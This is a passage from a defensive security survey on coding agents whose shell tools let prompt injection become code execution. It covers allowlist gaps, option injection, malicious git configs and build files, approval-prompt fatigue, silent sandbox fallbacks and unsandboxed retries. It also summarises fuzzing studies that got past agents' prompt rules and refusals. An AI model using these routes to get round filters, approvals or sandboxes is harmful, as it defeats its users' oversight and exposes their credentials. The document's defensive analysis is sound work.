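One agent had a broad allowlist and could run a project's tests without restriction. The test program had an option for starting other programs, including ones that weren't on the list. Another agent had a shorter allowlist, blocked several options known to be dangerous and asked for approval before creating files. Researchers found that its filter didn't check the options of two permitted programs, one that could create a file and another that could run it.

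In the last agent, a separate handler for each program checked the model's input and built the command, so the model didn't write whole commands. However, the handler for file searches put the model's search term directly into the argument list, and the search program read it as an option. Harnesses like these usually run programs without a shell, so removing the shell would not have solved the problem.

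Filtering the options is difficult. Common utilities have hundreds of options between them, and blocking them all would make the programs nearly useless. To block only the dangerous ones, a developer has to know what every option does in every version that users may have installed. AG2's read-only mode avoids some of this work by allowing programs that have no option to write a file or start another program. Its list includes `cat`, `ls` and `grep` but leaves out `find` and `git`, which many coding agents use constantly. A developer can add them back but, according to AG2, is then responsible for what they can do.

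Programs may also take instructions from files, where a check on the command can't detect them. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can start other programs named in a repository's configuration. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let a repository received from someone else run commands this way through seven coding agents. Four were still unpatched when the article appeared in September.

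Build tools are designed to run the commands in a project's build file. In one of Adversa AI's laboratory tests, a pull request changed the build file so that running the project's tests also deleted a file of cloud credentials. The agent, Plandex, read the build file and requested the usual two-word test command, which deleted the credentials. A developer might type the same command many times a day, and an allowlist that blocked it would also stop the agent from testing its own work.

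### Handlers that build the command themselves

A handler can avoid many of these problems by choosing the program and its options itself and letting the model supply only data. The argument-list version of the log counter already does most of this. It still fails on some ordinary searches, though. If a user wants to count lines containing the error code `-1`, the handler runs this command:

```
grep -c -1 app.log
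```

`grep` reads `-1` as an option that sets how many neighbouring lines to print. It then takes `app.log` as the search phrase and, with no file to search, waits for input that may never come. The value has changed the meaning of the command, even though nobody has attacked the tool.

Trail of Bits recommends putting a separator, written `--`, before any value that comes from outside. By convention, a program treats everything after the separator as data, even if it starts with a hyphen. A safer log counter that can search either of two logs might look like this:

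```python
LOGS = {"app": "/srv/logs/app.log",
        "web": "/srv/logs/web.log"}

def count_lines(phrase, log):
    if log not in LOGS:
        raise ValueError("unknown log")
    args = ["/usr/bin/grep", "-c", "-F", "--", phrase, LOGS[log]]
    result = subprocess.run(args, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The code gives `grep`'s full path, so a changed search path can't substitute another program with the same name. The `-F` option makes `grep` search for the literal text, so `10.5` no longer matches `1005`. The `--` separator makes `grep` treat `-1` as data rather than as an option.

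The model also chooses a log, but only by a short name that the handler looks up in a table. If the model could supply a file path instead, the separator would not stop it from choosing a password file, because a path is valid data. The handler should check the name against the table even if the tool's schema lists the two allowed names, since not every harness enforces its schema.

The phrase can still be almost anything. If it contains a line break, `grep` treats it as two phrases and counts the lines that contain either one. The count may then be wrong, but the phrase won't make `grep` start another program or write a file.

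This approach works only if the program follows the convention for separators, so a developer has to test whether it does. It also can't make a program safe if the program's normal function is to run what it receives. A Python interpreter with a fixed location, fixed options and a separator would still run whatever script the model chose.

### Ranking the checks

Trail of Bits considers a sandbox the most effective defence, a handler that builds the command the next best, and an allowlist of supposedly safe commands the weakest. The ranking makes sense given how much each defence requires the developer to know. An allowlist requires them to understand every option of every program on it, as well as any files that control how those programs behave. With a handler, they need to understand only one program and the few options it uses, and they can put the checks in one place. A sandbox limits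 what the process can reach, whichever option the model uses.

Handlers take more work, because a developer has to write and maintain one for each program. They also remove much of the flexibility that made a shell attractive. For developers who keep an allowlist, Trail of Bits advises making it much shorter, regularly checking it against public catalogues of programs that attackers misuse, and logging every command.

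Adversa AI is less enthusiastic about sandboxes. It argues that a container only changes where the damage happens, without checking the command, and helps little if the user's real files and credentials are inside. It also points out that operators often turn containers off, especially in automated systems. For an agent working directly on a developer's computer, it prefers a check like Continue's.

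Trail of Bits's case for sandboxing is stronger than Adversa AI's case for filtering. An operator can leave credentials out of a container, and the objection that people turn sandboxes off also applies to Continue, which let most of the harmful commands through when nobody was answering its approval prompts. Adversa AI is right that many developers run agents without a sandbox, and for them a careful filter is much better than a careless one. A filter is also useful inside a sandbox, where it can stop some harmful commands before they damage the project itself.

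### Human approval

Human approval can catch commands that a filter would allow. If a user asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake and it requests permission to install a network tool, the user can see that something is wrong, even if both the program and its options are on the allowlist. Approval also lets the user stop mistakes that no attacker caused. Docker's agent asks for confirmation before every shell command by default.

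Human approval interrupts the user. If an agent makes 300 tool calls during a job and the harness requires approval for one in ten, the user has to answer 30 prompts. Continue's check adds to the number because it requires approval for many harmless commands, including ones that use a variable for the user's home folder or put today's date in a folder's name. Adversa AI found that a developer has to confirm several such commands in a session.

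Nearly all approval requests will be for harmless commands. If a user answers 30 a day and one in 5,000 involves an attack, they will approve harmless commands for about five and a half months, on average, before they see a dangerous one, and by then they may not be reading the requests closely.

Vendors have responded by asking users for approval less often. Docker offers a setting that approves every tool call. In August 2026, LM Studio's *Bionic 1.1.0* (2026) announced automatic review of shell commands and fewer approval prompts for commands that the user's request implies. Fewer prompts could improve safety if users pay more attention to those that remain, but only if the harness chooses well which ones to drop. A command that the user's request implies can still be dangerous, as with the altered build file.

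An approval prompt is useful only if the user can tell what will happen. Plandex asks the model for a multi-line script and has the user approve it all at once, so one dangerous line may be easy to miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that untrusted text can also shape the description the user sees when deciding whether to approve a command. The harness should therefore show the exact program and arguments it is about to run, and not rely on the model's summary.

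An outsider may be able to remove the approval prompt. Adversa AI found that Aider, a command-line coding agent, reads settings from a file in the project's repository. An attacker could use that file in a malicious repository to make Aider run a test command of the attacker's choice after the user accepted the first edit, even if the user had not turned on automatic testing. Adversa AI advises users to treat such settings files as untrusted code. A harness could also ignore repository settings that weaken approval and accept them only from the user's own configuration.

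When an agent runs overnight or in an automated build, nobody is there to approve commands, so the harness has to either refuse the ones it would normally ask about or run them anyway. Refusing is safer, but some jobs will stop halfway, and a developer will later have to decide whether to add the refused command to the allowlist.

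## Limits enforced outside the model: narrow tools, restricted interpreters and sandboxes

A developer can plan for the case where the model follows an attacker's instructions, the filter misses the resulting command and the user approves it without reading it. This means working out what the process could still do if an attacker fully controlled the model's output. Because that depends on the handler, the operating system and the credentials within reach, rather than on how well the model resists prompt injection, it stays the same when attacks improve or the developer switches models.

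A developer can work out what an attacker could do through a process by listing the files it can read or change, the machines it can connect to, the programs it can start and the credentials it can use. For example, suppose the log counter that builds a shell string runs on a company server under an ordinary account. An attacker could read and change whatever that account can, connect to other machines on the company's network, start any installed program and copy the access keys in the process's environment. An operator who can't accept that has to restrict at least one of these kinds of access.

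An attacker who controls the model controls all of the agent's tools, so the developer has to consider them together. A tool that reads private documents and a tool that fetches web pages may each be harmless alone, but an agent with both can send a private document to an attacker's server. Limits on the process also can't guarantee a truthful answer. Even if a tool counts errors correctly, an attacker can make the model report a different number.

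### Narrow tools

The strictest limit is to give the model no interpreter. A narrow tool does one job and accepts only typed values, such as a number within a range, a name from a short list or a phrase to search for. The log counter that takes a phrase and a log's short name is a narrow tool. It would be narrower if the handler counted the matching lines itself instead of running `grep`, which could parse the phrase as an option.

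A narrow tool can also use a credential without exposing it. Suppose a customer support agent needs to look up orders. If the model writes its own database queries in a shell, the shell needs the database password, and an attacker can read any table that password gives access to. If the model can only call `order_status` with an order number, the handler keeps the password and runs one fixed query.

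The handler still has to check who is asking. If it accepts any order number, an attacker can use it to look up other customers' orders, making it a confused deputy. It should take the customer's identity from the login session, which the model can't change, and confirm that the order belongs to that customer. Type checking doesn't prevent this attack, because another customer's order number also has the right type.

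Narrow tools make the agent less flexible. A user who wants the number of errors in each hour has to wait for a developer to write another tool.

### A shell that starts no programs

Datadog's *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)* describes a compromise between a narrow tool and a shell. Datadog sells monitoring software, and its MCP server lets agents investigate problems on customers' machines. The agent writes familiar shell commands, and rshell interprets them in place of an ordinary shell.

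Datadog's backend forwards the command to the Private Action Runner, a program the customer has installed on the machine. An interpreter inside that program, rshell, runs the command without starting Bash or any other shell and returns the output to the agent through the backend. If the command calls `grep`, rshell uses its own version, written in Go, instead of the machine's.

rshell has about 40 commands and supports much of the usual syntax, including pipelines, loops, variables and wildcards. An agent could count errors with this line:

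```
grep ERROR app.log | wc -l
```

Because rshell has no command that writes to the file system, an attacker who controlled the model could not create, change or delete files. They could read files only in allowlisted directories and, by default, could not start any program installed on the machine. The network commands are for diagnosis, such as listing open connections. rshell also starts with an empty environment, so its commands don't inherit access keys from the runner.

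rshell avoids mismatches between a filter and a shell, because it interprets the command itself. If an agent sent it `ls docs ; date`, the second half would fail, because rshell has no `date` command.

Dangerous options are also easier to deal with, because Datadog wrote its own versions of the standard utilities and they have only the options it implemented. Its `sort` can't save to a file, and its `find` can run only other commands that rshell permits.

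An attacker could still read everything in the permitted directories, which is serious if one of them holds a settings file with a password. Customers can allow fewer directories and commands in their own configuration, and Datadog's example allows only two of each. A bug in one of rshell's commands would also be a bug in a program running directly on the customer's machine. Datadog can switch off an individual command from its backend if someone finds such a bug.

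An agent using rshell can find out why a service failed but can't restart it. It also can't install a package or run a project's tests, so rshell suits diagnosis much better than software development.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A coding agent has to run programs that nobody has checked, including ones it has just written. Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its *Sandboxing* documentation notes that permission rules are of limited use when an agent wants to run a complicated script. A sandbox lets the script run while the operating system blocks access to anything the script isn't allowed to reach.

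According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox does this with Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, and with a program called bubblewrap on Linux. The limits cover each shell command and every process it starts, so if a routine test command runs a build file that an attacker has altered, the attacker's code runs under the same limits as the tests.

On Linux, a sandboxed command has no direct connection to the network and can only send requests to a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested host's name against lists of allowed and denied domains, then makes or refuses the connection. Most database clients don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host.

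Anthropic designed the sandbox to limit both file and network access because either limit is weak alone. If the network were open, an attacker could send out the keys a programmer uses to log in to other machines. If file access were unrestricted, an attacker could regain network access by changing the system's own programs or settings.

A container gives a group of processes its own set of files but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as the option with the strongest separation and the most setup effort. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes an intermediate option on Linux, gVisor, which handles a container's requests in a second kernel instead of sending them straight to the host's. Trail of Bits also lists WebAssembly, a format for running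 programs inside a tightly restricted environment, which NVIDIA has explored for agents.

With any boundary, the operator still decides which host folders to make available inside it, whether to allow network access and which credentials to supply.

The boundary also has to include the right processes. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. For unsupervised sessions, Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient and recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

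### Keeping credentials out of reach

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025) introduces AgentFuzz, a program that searches agents for exploitable flaws. The paper points out that a container holding an API key still exposes the key. An attacker who has the key can use it from anywhere without escaping the container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* similarly warns that if Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project could send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

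One solution is to remove credentials before the agent starts. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex divides a job into two phases. During setup, scripts can use the network and any secrets the user has configured, for example to install private packages. Codex then deletes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

That doesn't help an agent that has to log in to something while it works. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* describes how the command-line version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, handles this case. Sandboxed commands receive a meaningless placeholder instead of the user's GitHub token. When a command sends a request, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real token, but only if the request is going to an approved address over an encrypted connection. Code in the sandbox can copy the placeholder, but the copy is useless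 elsewhere. Users can protect other secrets the same way, and Claude Code has a comparable feature.

Placeholders keep code in the sandbox from stealing the credential but not from misusing it. If the user's token permits changes to ten repositories, the code may be able to send the proxy a request to change any of them, and the proxy will supply the token. This makes the proxy a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler. GitHub reduces the risk by tying each Git credential to its original host and repository path. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issue a more limited credential for use inside it. This limited credential is close to the capability that Hardy proposed in 1988.

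### Four designs for counting log lines

Suppose a server holds two logs, and the agent's account can also read a settings file that contains a database password. The agent's job is to count errors. A developer could give it one of these designs:

| Design | What a controlled model could reach | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Open shell under the agent's account | Every file, program and network service available to the account, including the database | None |
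| Filtered shell that permits only `grep`, `wc` and `ls`, with no real shell behind it | Any file the account can read, including the password, plus whatever an overlooked option or a gap in the filter allows | Pipelines, wildcards and all other programs |
| Narrow tool that takes a phrase and a log's short name | The number of lines in either log that contain a chosen phrase | Everything except counting |
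| Sandboxed shell in a container with read-only copies of the logs, no network and no credentials | The full text of both logs and any program in the container | Work that needs the network, live services or other files |

The filtered shell is weaker than it first appears because, even if its filter has no gaps, `grep` can print the settings file as easily as it can search a log. The developer could add a check on file paths, but the result would be close to a narrow tool.

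The narrow tool reveals very little. An attacker could test phrases one at a time to learn which appear in the logs, but could not read a line directly. The sandboxed shell exposes the logs' full text, which may include customers' names or addresses. The model receives that text as a tool result, so if the agent has another tool that sends email, the text could leak even though the container has no network connection.

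The narrow tool is the best choice for a job as predictable as counting. The sandboxed shell makes more sense for investigating an unfamiliar fault, when nobody knows in advance which searches will help. rshell, limited to the log directory, would expose the same text as the sandboxed shell but would not let an attacker run their own programs.

### How isolation fails in practice

CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, offered a Code Interpreter Tool that was supposed to run Python inside a Docker container. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes four flaws reported by Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata. If the developer had enabled the tool, an attacker could exploit them through direct or indirect prompt injection.

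Two of the flaws arose when the tool couldn't reach Docker. It then ran the code in SandboxPython, a weaker environment that relied on a denylist of Python modules. The list omitted a module that lets Python call C functions, so code could escape (CVE-2026-2275). The tool could also switch to SandboxPython if Docker stopped during a running deployment (CVE-2026-2287). CrewAI replied that the tool checked for Docker before each execution and that its documentation described the fallback, but acknowledged that the fallback was silent and that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout.

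A developer could therefore have tested an agent with Docker running, found it isolated, and later deployed it on a server where Docker wasn't running. The agent would have kept answering questions normally. If the tool had refused to run without Docker, users would have complained and someone would have fixed the server.

The other two flaws were in tools that the container would not have covered. A tool for loading JSON files did not check the file path, so an attacker could read other files on the server (CVE-2026-2285). Search tools did not check URLs, so an attacker could make them fetch data from internal and cloud services (CVE-2026-2286). The CERT Coordination Center warns that attackers could use both flaws to steal credentials.

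When the centre published its note on 30 March 2026, no complete patch existed. In a statement dated 20 May, CrewAI says its current releases fix all four flaws. It removed the Code Interpreter Tool and both of its execution environments, and now tells developers to use an external sandbox. It also added checks on paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools, though a setting can turn these checks off.

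Other products differ in what they do when isolation isn't available. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if its sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing. A user or administrator can make it exit instead. The GitHub Copilot app is safer in this respect. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, if the operating system can't enforce the requested limits, the shell fails with an error instead of running without them.

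A working sandbox may also let some commands run outside it by design. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. A person or a classifier decides, depending on the mode, but if the user already has a rule allowing the command, the unsandboxed retry is approved without a prompt. Copilot's command-line version also offers a retry outside the sandbox. GitHub warns that an approved retry bypasses the credential placeholders, so the command may receive real secrets. Users can turn these retries off in both products.

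Network allowlists can permit more than they appear to. Anthropic cautions that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can give an attacker somewhere to send data. By default, its proxy accepts the host name the program supplies and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list. In Copilot's sandbox on Windows, programs that ignore the proxy settings can connect directly, bypassing the host rules.

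Programs on the host that trust files or messages from a sandbox can also undo its protection.

### What coding agents isolate by default

The default limits of the main coding agents differ considerably. The table is based on vendor documentation as it stood between June and November 2026, and the Codex page is the oldest. The last two columns apply when the sandbox is on.

| Agent | Sandbox for local commands | Where commands can write | Internet access |
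|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user enables it | Working directory, a temporary folder and any directories the user adds | Needs approval for each new domain |
| Codex | On | Current workspace and temporary folders | Off |
| Gemini CLI on macOS | The user enables it for the whole program | Project directory | On |
| Copilot's command-line version | Off until the user enables it | Working directory, temporary folders, the repository's Git data and some caches | On |

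Codex has the safest defaults of the four. It asks for approval before a command uses the network or edits a file outside the workspace. It also has a native sandbox on Windows, where Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user works inside a Linux environment. OpenAI also publishes a configuration that restricts Codex to its two sandboxed modes, so users can't switch to full access.

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default. That includes files that hold credentials, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block. The user has to name each file or environment variable to protect, or turn on a setting that hides most personal files outside the working directory. Codex offers similar control in a beta feature. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets commands edit a project but hides the environment files where developers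 often keep passwords.

Gemini CLI's default profile on macOS lets commands read widely and use the network freely. The sandbox would stop an attacker from damaging files outside the project but probably not from copying private ones. Google provides stricter profiles that users can select. Copilot restricts reading more and does not give commands access to the user's whole home directory. By default, however, it lets them read the settings of developer tools, including access tokens for package registries, while outbound connections are on.

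Many individual users can no longer run Gemini CLI. Google (2026) announced that it would stop serving free users and AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June 2026, and directed them to a new program, Antigravity CLI. Companies with Standard or Enterprise licences and customers with paid API keys kept access. The blogger DeepakNess quotes an earlier version of Google's documentation for the wider Antigravity platform, in which the terminal sandbox was off by default and available only on macOS. Google said then that the default might change.

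In version 1.14, Zed turned on sandboxing by default for all users of its built-in agent. The default matters because people who never open the settings are also unlikely to have thought about what an attacker could do with their agent.

### Is a sandbox worth its cost?

In their 2024 study of LLMSmith, Liu and colleagues raised doubts about the cost of sandboxing. Trail of Bits ranked sandboxes first in 2025. It noted that cloud versions of coding agents already used them and argued that programs on users' own computers should have the same protection.

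Computing costs are now a weak objection. Google describes the overhead of a container as minimal once the user has built it. GitHub includes local sandboxing in a standard Copilot subscription. At the preview prices that it listed in June 2026 for cloud sandboxes, a session with 4 GiB of memory costs about 13 cents an hour:

```
3,600 × ($0.000024 + 4 × $0.000003) ≈ $0.13
```

The first price is per second of running time, and the second is per GiB of memory per second. Storage for a paused session costs extra.

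Sandboxes also still slow users down considerably. Trail of Bits acknowledges that it is difficult to choose permissions that allow legitimate work and block the rest. Anthropic's documentation lists many ordinary tasks that fail in Claude Code's sandbox, including all `docker` commands and, on macOS, some common ways of exchanging code with a Git server. For several of these, it suggests excluding the command from the sandbox, which lets the command run with the user's full access. DeepakNess turned Antigravity's sandbox off because it kept asking him to run the same command to change a folder's ownership.

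For any agent that reads strangers' text and runs general commands, a few failed commands do much less harm than a stolen database password. But if a sandbox annoys its users, they will add a long list of exceptions or turn it off. Vendors can do more than individual developers to prevent this, by making common tools work inside the sandbox and by offering narrower permissions when something fails.

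### Separating untrusted data from the choice of actions

All of these limits reduce what a controlled model can do. Another approach tries to stop untrusted text from controlling the choice of actions, even if a model treats all of it as true. In an early version that Willison proposed in 2023, the model with access to tools never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads it instead.

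Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* with a system called CaMeL. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. If the program needs a value from an untrusted document, such as a date or a summary, the second model reads the document and returns that value.

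Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the errors in a web server's log and email the summary to a colleague, Priya. The first model might write this program:

```python
text = read_log("web")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the errors", text)
send_email("priya@example.com", summary)
```

The log contains text from strangers, and one of them could trick the second model into writing a false summary. But the stranger can influence only the value of `summary`, because the program already specifies the recipient and has no step that runs a command or opens another file.

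Some requests make an action depend on untrusted data. If the user asks the agent to reply to the address given in a document, whoever wrote the document chooses the recipient. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before every tool call. The policy might let the agent send a public timetable to that address but not a private contract. These labelled values provide the separate parameters that Hardy's remedy needs and an ordinary prompt lacks.

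Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that involve email, banking, travel and workplace chat. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognising attacks. But the guarantee covers only what the policies forbid, so it doesn't rule out the false summary. Someone also has to write the policies, and a strict policy may require the user to approve actions often.

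The benchmark's tasks are also more predictable than programming. An agent that fixes a bug usually can't plan its commands from the user's request alone, because the next command depends on an error message or on code it hasn't read yet. If the first model reads the error message before it chooses a command, whoever wrote the message can influence the choice again. A developer could limit that influence to a choice among fixed next steps, such as rerunning the tests or opening a project file. Even then, running the tests would execute whatever code the project contains, and only a sandbox would limit what that code could reach.

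## How often the flaw is found, and when it counts as a vulnerability

Since 2024, several research teams have searched on a larger scale for RCE by proxy and closely related flaws, some by testing software and others by sorting through published vulnerability records. One team found flaws in 14 of 20 popular agents, while another found 106 flaws in almost 40,000 MCP server repositories. The teams studied very different software and didn't use the same definition of a flaw. Researchers and vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw, especially when an agent has a shell tool meant to run commands.

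### Tracing data from source to sink

The testing tools automate the source-to-sink tracing that security reviewers do by hand. A tool starts with a list of sinks, such as Python's `eval` and the functions that start a shell. It then finds every place where the program calls one and works out whether an outsider's text could reach that call unchecked.

LLMSmith, from 2024, does this by static analysis, examining source code without running it. Liu and colleagues used it to extract 51 chains of function calls from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds. They then reported 20 flaws, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities.

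The same team then looked for applications that these flaws might affect by searching public repositories for projects that used the vulnerable functions and app markets for products with similar descriptions. They tested 51 applications and successfully attacked 17, gaining remote code execution in 16 and injecting a database query in the other. The researchers had picked applications that looked vulnerable, which may explain the high success rate of one in three.

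Static analysis has particular trouble with agents. A dispatcher looks up a handler by the name the model wrote, so the source code may have no line that explicitly calls that handler. An analysis tool can miss the call or infer one that doesn't exist.

A different team ran LLMSmith on 20 agents for *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). LLMSmith reported 342 flaws, but only 10 were real. In the false alarms, the user often couldn't control the value that reached the sink, or the developer had already added an effective check. LLMSmith also missed 25 real flaws, 16 of them because it looked for only three sink functions.

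Their own system, AgentFuzz, uses static analysis mainly to choose its targets. It then runs the agent, sends it requests in ordinary language and checks whether harmless test data reaches a sink. It reports a flaw only if the data gets there, and all 34 flaws it reported were real.

AgentFuzz also found 34 of the 35 flaws in the comparison, but that total includes only real flaws that at least one of the two systems found. To check for missed flaws, the researchers reviewed a random sample of 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had cleared and found one that was vulnerable. In that agent, text from one message reached the sink only during a later exchange. At the same rate, the 828 sinks that AgentFuzz examined would include nine or ten more flaws.

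### Popular agents and MCP servers

The AgentFuzz study tested 20 open-source agents, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks) and a web service that an outsider might reach. It found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, including the widely used AutoGPT. The researchers count 23 CVE identifiers for these flaws.

Harmless test data shows only that a path exists, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether real attacks would work, and found that all 34 flaws were exploitable. In 14 cases they first had to overcome the agent's prompt rules or the model's own refusals, and in 5 they had to escape restrictions on the code the agent ran. They observe that agent developers tend to put safety rules in the prompt even where a check in code would be suitable. TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, told its model to reject requests that carried security risks,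 but AgentFuzz still found a flaw in it. The agent Bisheng had a check that let only certain numeric values reach one of its `eval` calls, and that check held, though AgentFuzz found seven flaws elsewhere in Bisheng.

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ChainFuzzer* that testing tools one at a time misses most of the danger, because agents pass data from tool to tool. In their example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run code from an unknown source. ChainFuzzer starts from a tool that contains a sink and works backwards to other tools that could supply its input, directly or through a shared file or database record.

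The team tested 20 popular open-source agents, which had 998 tools between them, and reproduced 365 flaws in 19 of the agents. Of these flaws, 302 required more than one tool. Command injection accounted for 121 of the 365 and code injection for 79, so 200 involved running commands or code directly. The others let an attacker send unwanted network requests, alter database queries or insert text into a template that the program evaluates. In 140 cases the hostile text came from something the agent read, such as a web page, and in the rest it came from the user.

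AgentFuzz had already tested thirteen of these agents and found 31 flaws in them, about 2.4 per agent, while ChainFuzzer averaged 18 per agent across its whole sample. The agents had changed between the studies, and ChainFuzzer looked for longer paths, but the two teams probably also counted flaws differently. Only 199 of the 998 tools contained a sink, so some of those tools must account for more than one of the 365 flaws. Repairing a tool that several chains lead to may therefore remove several flaws at once.

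In the largest search, which covered MCP servers, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026, *VIPER-MCP*) scanned 39,884 open-source repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE identifiers when they wrote. They counted a flaw only after an agent had called the vulnerable tool and they had observed the effect. Not all of these flaws allow remote code execution, because the scan also covered path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, and flaws that let an attacker choose where the server sends network requests.

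One of the command injection flaws was in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop inside a container. Its tool for writing files inserted the unchecked file path into a shell string, much as the unsafe log counter does with a phrase, so an attacker could run commands with full administrator rights inside the container.

Sun and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of them. It missed 10 of the flawed servers and wrongly flagged none of the others. Two existing scanners missed 83 and 95 of the flawed servers and wrongly flagged 56 and 32 of the others. One of these scanners, from Cisco, judges tools partly by their descriptions, which can be the same for a safe and an unsafe handler.

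The result also depends on which model writes the test requests. Across five models, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on 0 to 88 of the 130 flawed servers. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst because it usually refused to write such requests. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote them, the number stayed between 83 and 88 whichever of the five models operated the tools. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had found much larger differences between the models they attacked. VIPER-MCP keeps revising a request until the request succeeds or the attempts run out, which may explain why using a more cautious model to operate the tools made so little difference.

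### What the vulnerability records contain

Many published flaws in AI software have little to do with AI, such as a faulty login page in a web interface for a language model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these flaws from those in which the model matters.

An LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability has been defined as "a software vulnerability triggered by the action of LLMs". The model might write the harmful code, choose a tool or its arguments, or produce output that another program handles unsafely. An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability is also in software that uses language models, but an attacker can exploit it without the model doing anything. For example, a library that runs hidden code while loading a malicious model file has an ecosystem vulnerability, because the attack succeeds before the model produces any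 output.

Ma and colleagues began with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. They searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in those components and found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five researchers then examined the records by hand. They judged 116 of the flaws relevant to language models and found that 41, or 1.4 per cent of the full collection, needed the model in the chain of exploitation. An earlier dataset had a similar share, with 11 such cases among 1,229 vulnerabilities.

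The resulting dataset, LiLCVE, divides the 41 into five categories:

| Category | Flaws | How the model is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | A program runs code that the model wrote, as in LangChain's mathematics chain |
| Generated queries | 7 | A database runs a query that the model wrote |
| Agent or tool actions | 7 | The model chooses a tool or its arguments for a privileged action |
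| Rendering of output | 4 | An interface displays the model's output unsafely, for example as part of a web page |
| Parsing or dispatch | 3 | The code that reads the model's output handles it unsafely, as in vLLM |

Of the 41 flaws, 51.2 per cent were rated critical. This is unsurprising, since almost half of them involve running code that the model wrote. The share among all such flaws may be lower, because bounty hunters have more reason to look for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a server than for one that misformats a page.

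The five categories also cover more than RCE by proxy. For example, a rendering flaw may run a script in a visitor's browser without giving the attacker control of the server.

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories for terms connected with language models. They found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 and compared two ways of classifying them.

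The first was the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, whose labels describe what is wrong with the code. Code injection (CWE-94) was the most common label, with 24 cases. Command injection appeared 22 times under the general label CWE-77 and 19 times under CWE-78, which covers operating-system commands. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness specific to language models. But advisory writers choose from the existing CWE list, so a new class would be slow to show up in a count of their labels.

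The other classification came from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. Its list of ten risks for language model applications describes how a system becomes exposed. Two of the researchers applied it by hand to a random sample of 100 advisories, and could give an advisory more than one label. Four of the categories are especially relevant to agents that run commands:

| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 | Meaning |
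|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 | Risk from compromised models, data, tools or other components |
| Excessive Agency | 20 | The model has too much autonomy or too many permissions |
| Prompt Injection | 18 | Input makes the model behave in ways its developer didn't intend |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 | A program uses the model's output without checking it |

Seven advisories had the last three labels together, the combination that most closely matches RCE by proxy. GitHub's records have no field for whether a model took part, so counting such cases requires reading the advisories.

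### Why the figures don't give a rate for all agents

| Search | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks | 20 flaws |
| LLMSmith | 51 applications that looked vulnerable | 17 successfully attacked |
| AgentFuzz | 20 popular agents with web services | 34 flaws in 14 agents |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 popular agents with several tools | 365 flaws in 19 agents |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 MCP server repositories | 106 flaws |
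| LiLCVE | 2,888 published vulnerabilities | 41 needed the model |
| GitHub advisories | 100 that concerned language model software | 18 involved prompt injection |

AgentFuzz found flaws in 70 per cent of its agents, while VIPER-MCP found about one flaw for every 376 repositories. Both results can be correct, because AgentFuzz chose large, well-known applications with many features, whereas a huge collection of MCP servers includes many small projects that may have no dangerous function at all. The AgentFuzz percentage would therefore be far too high for a typical MCP server, and the VIPER-MCP figure far too low for a popular agent.

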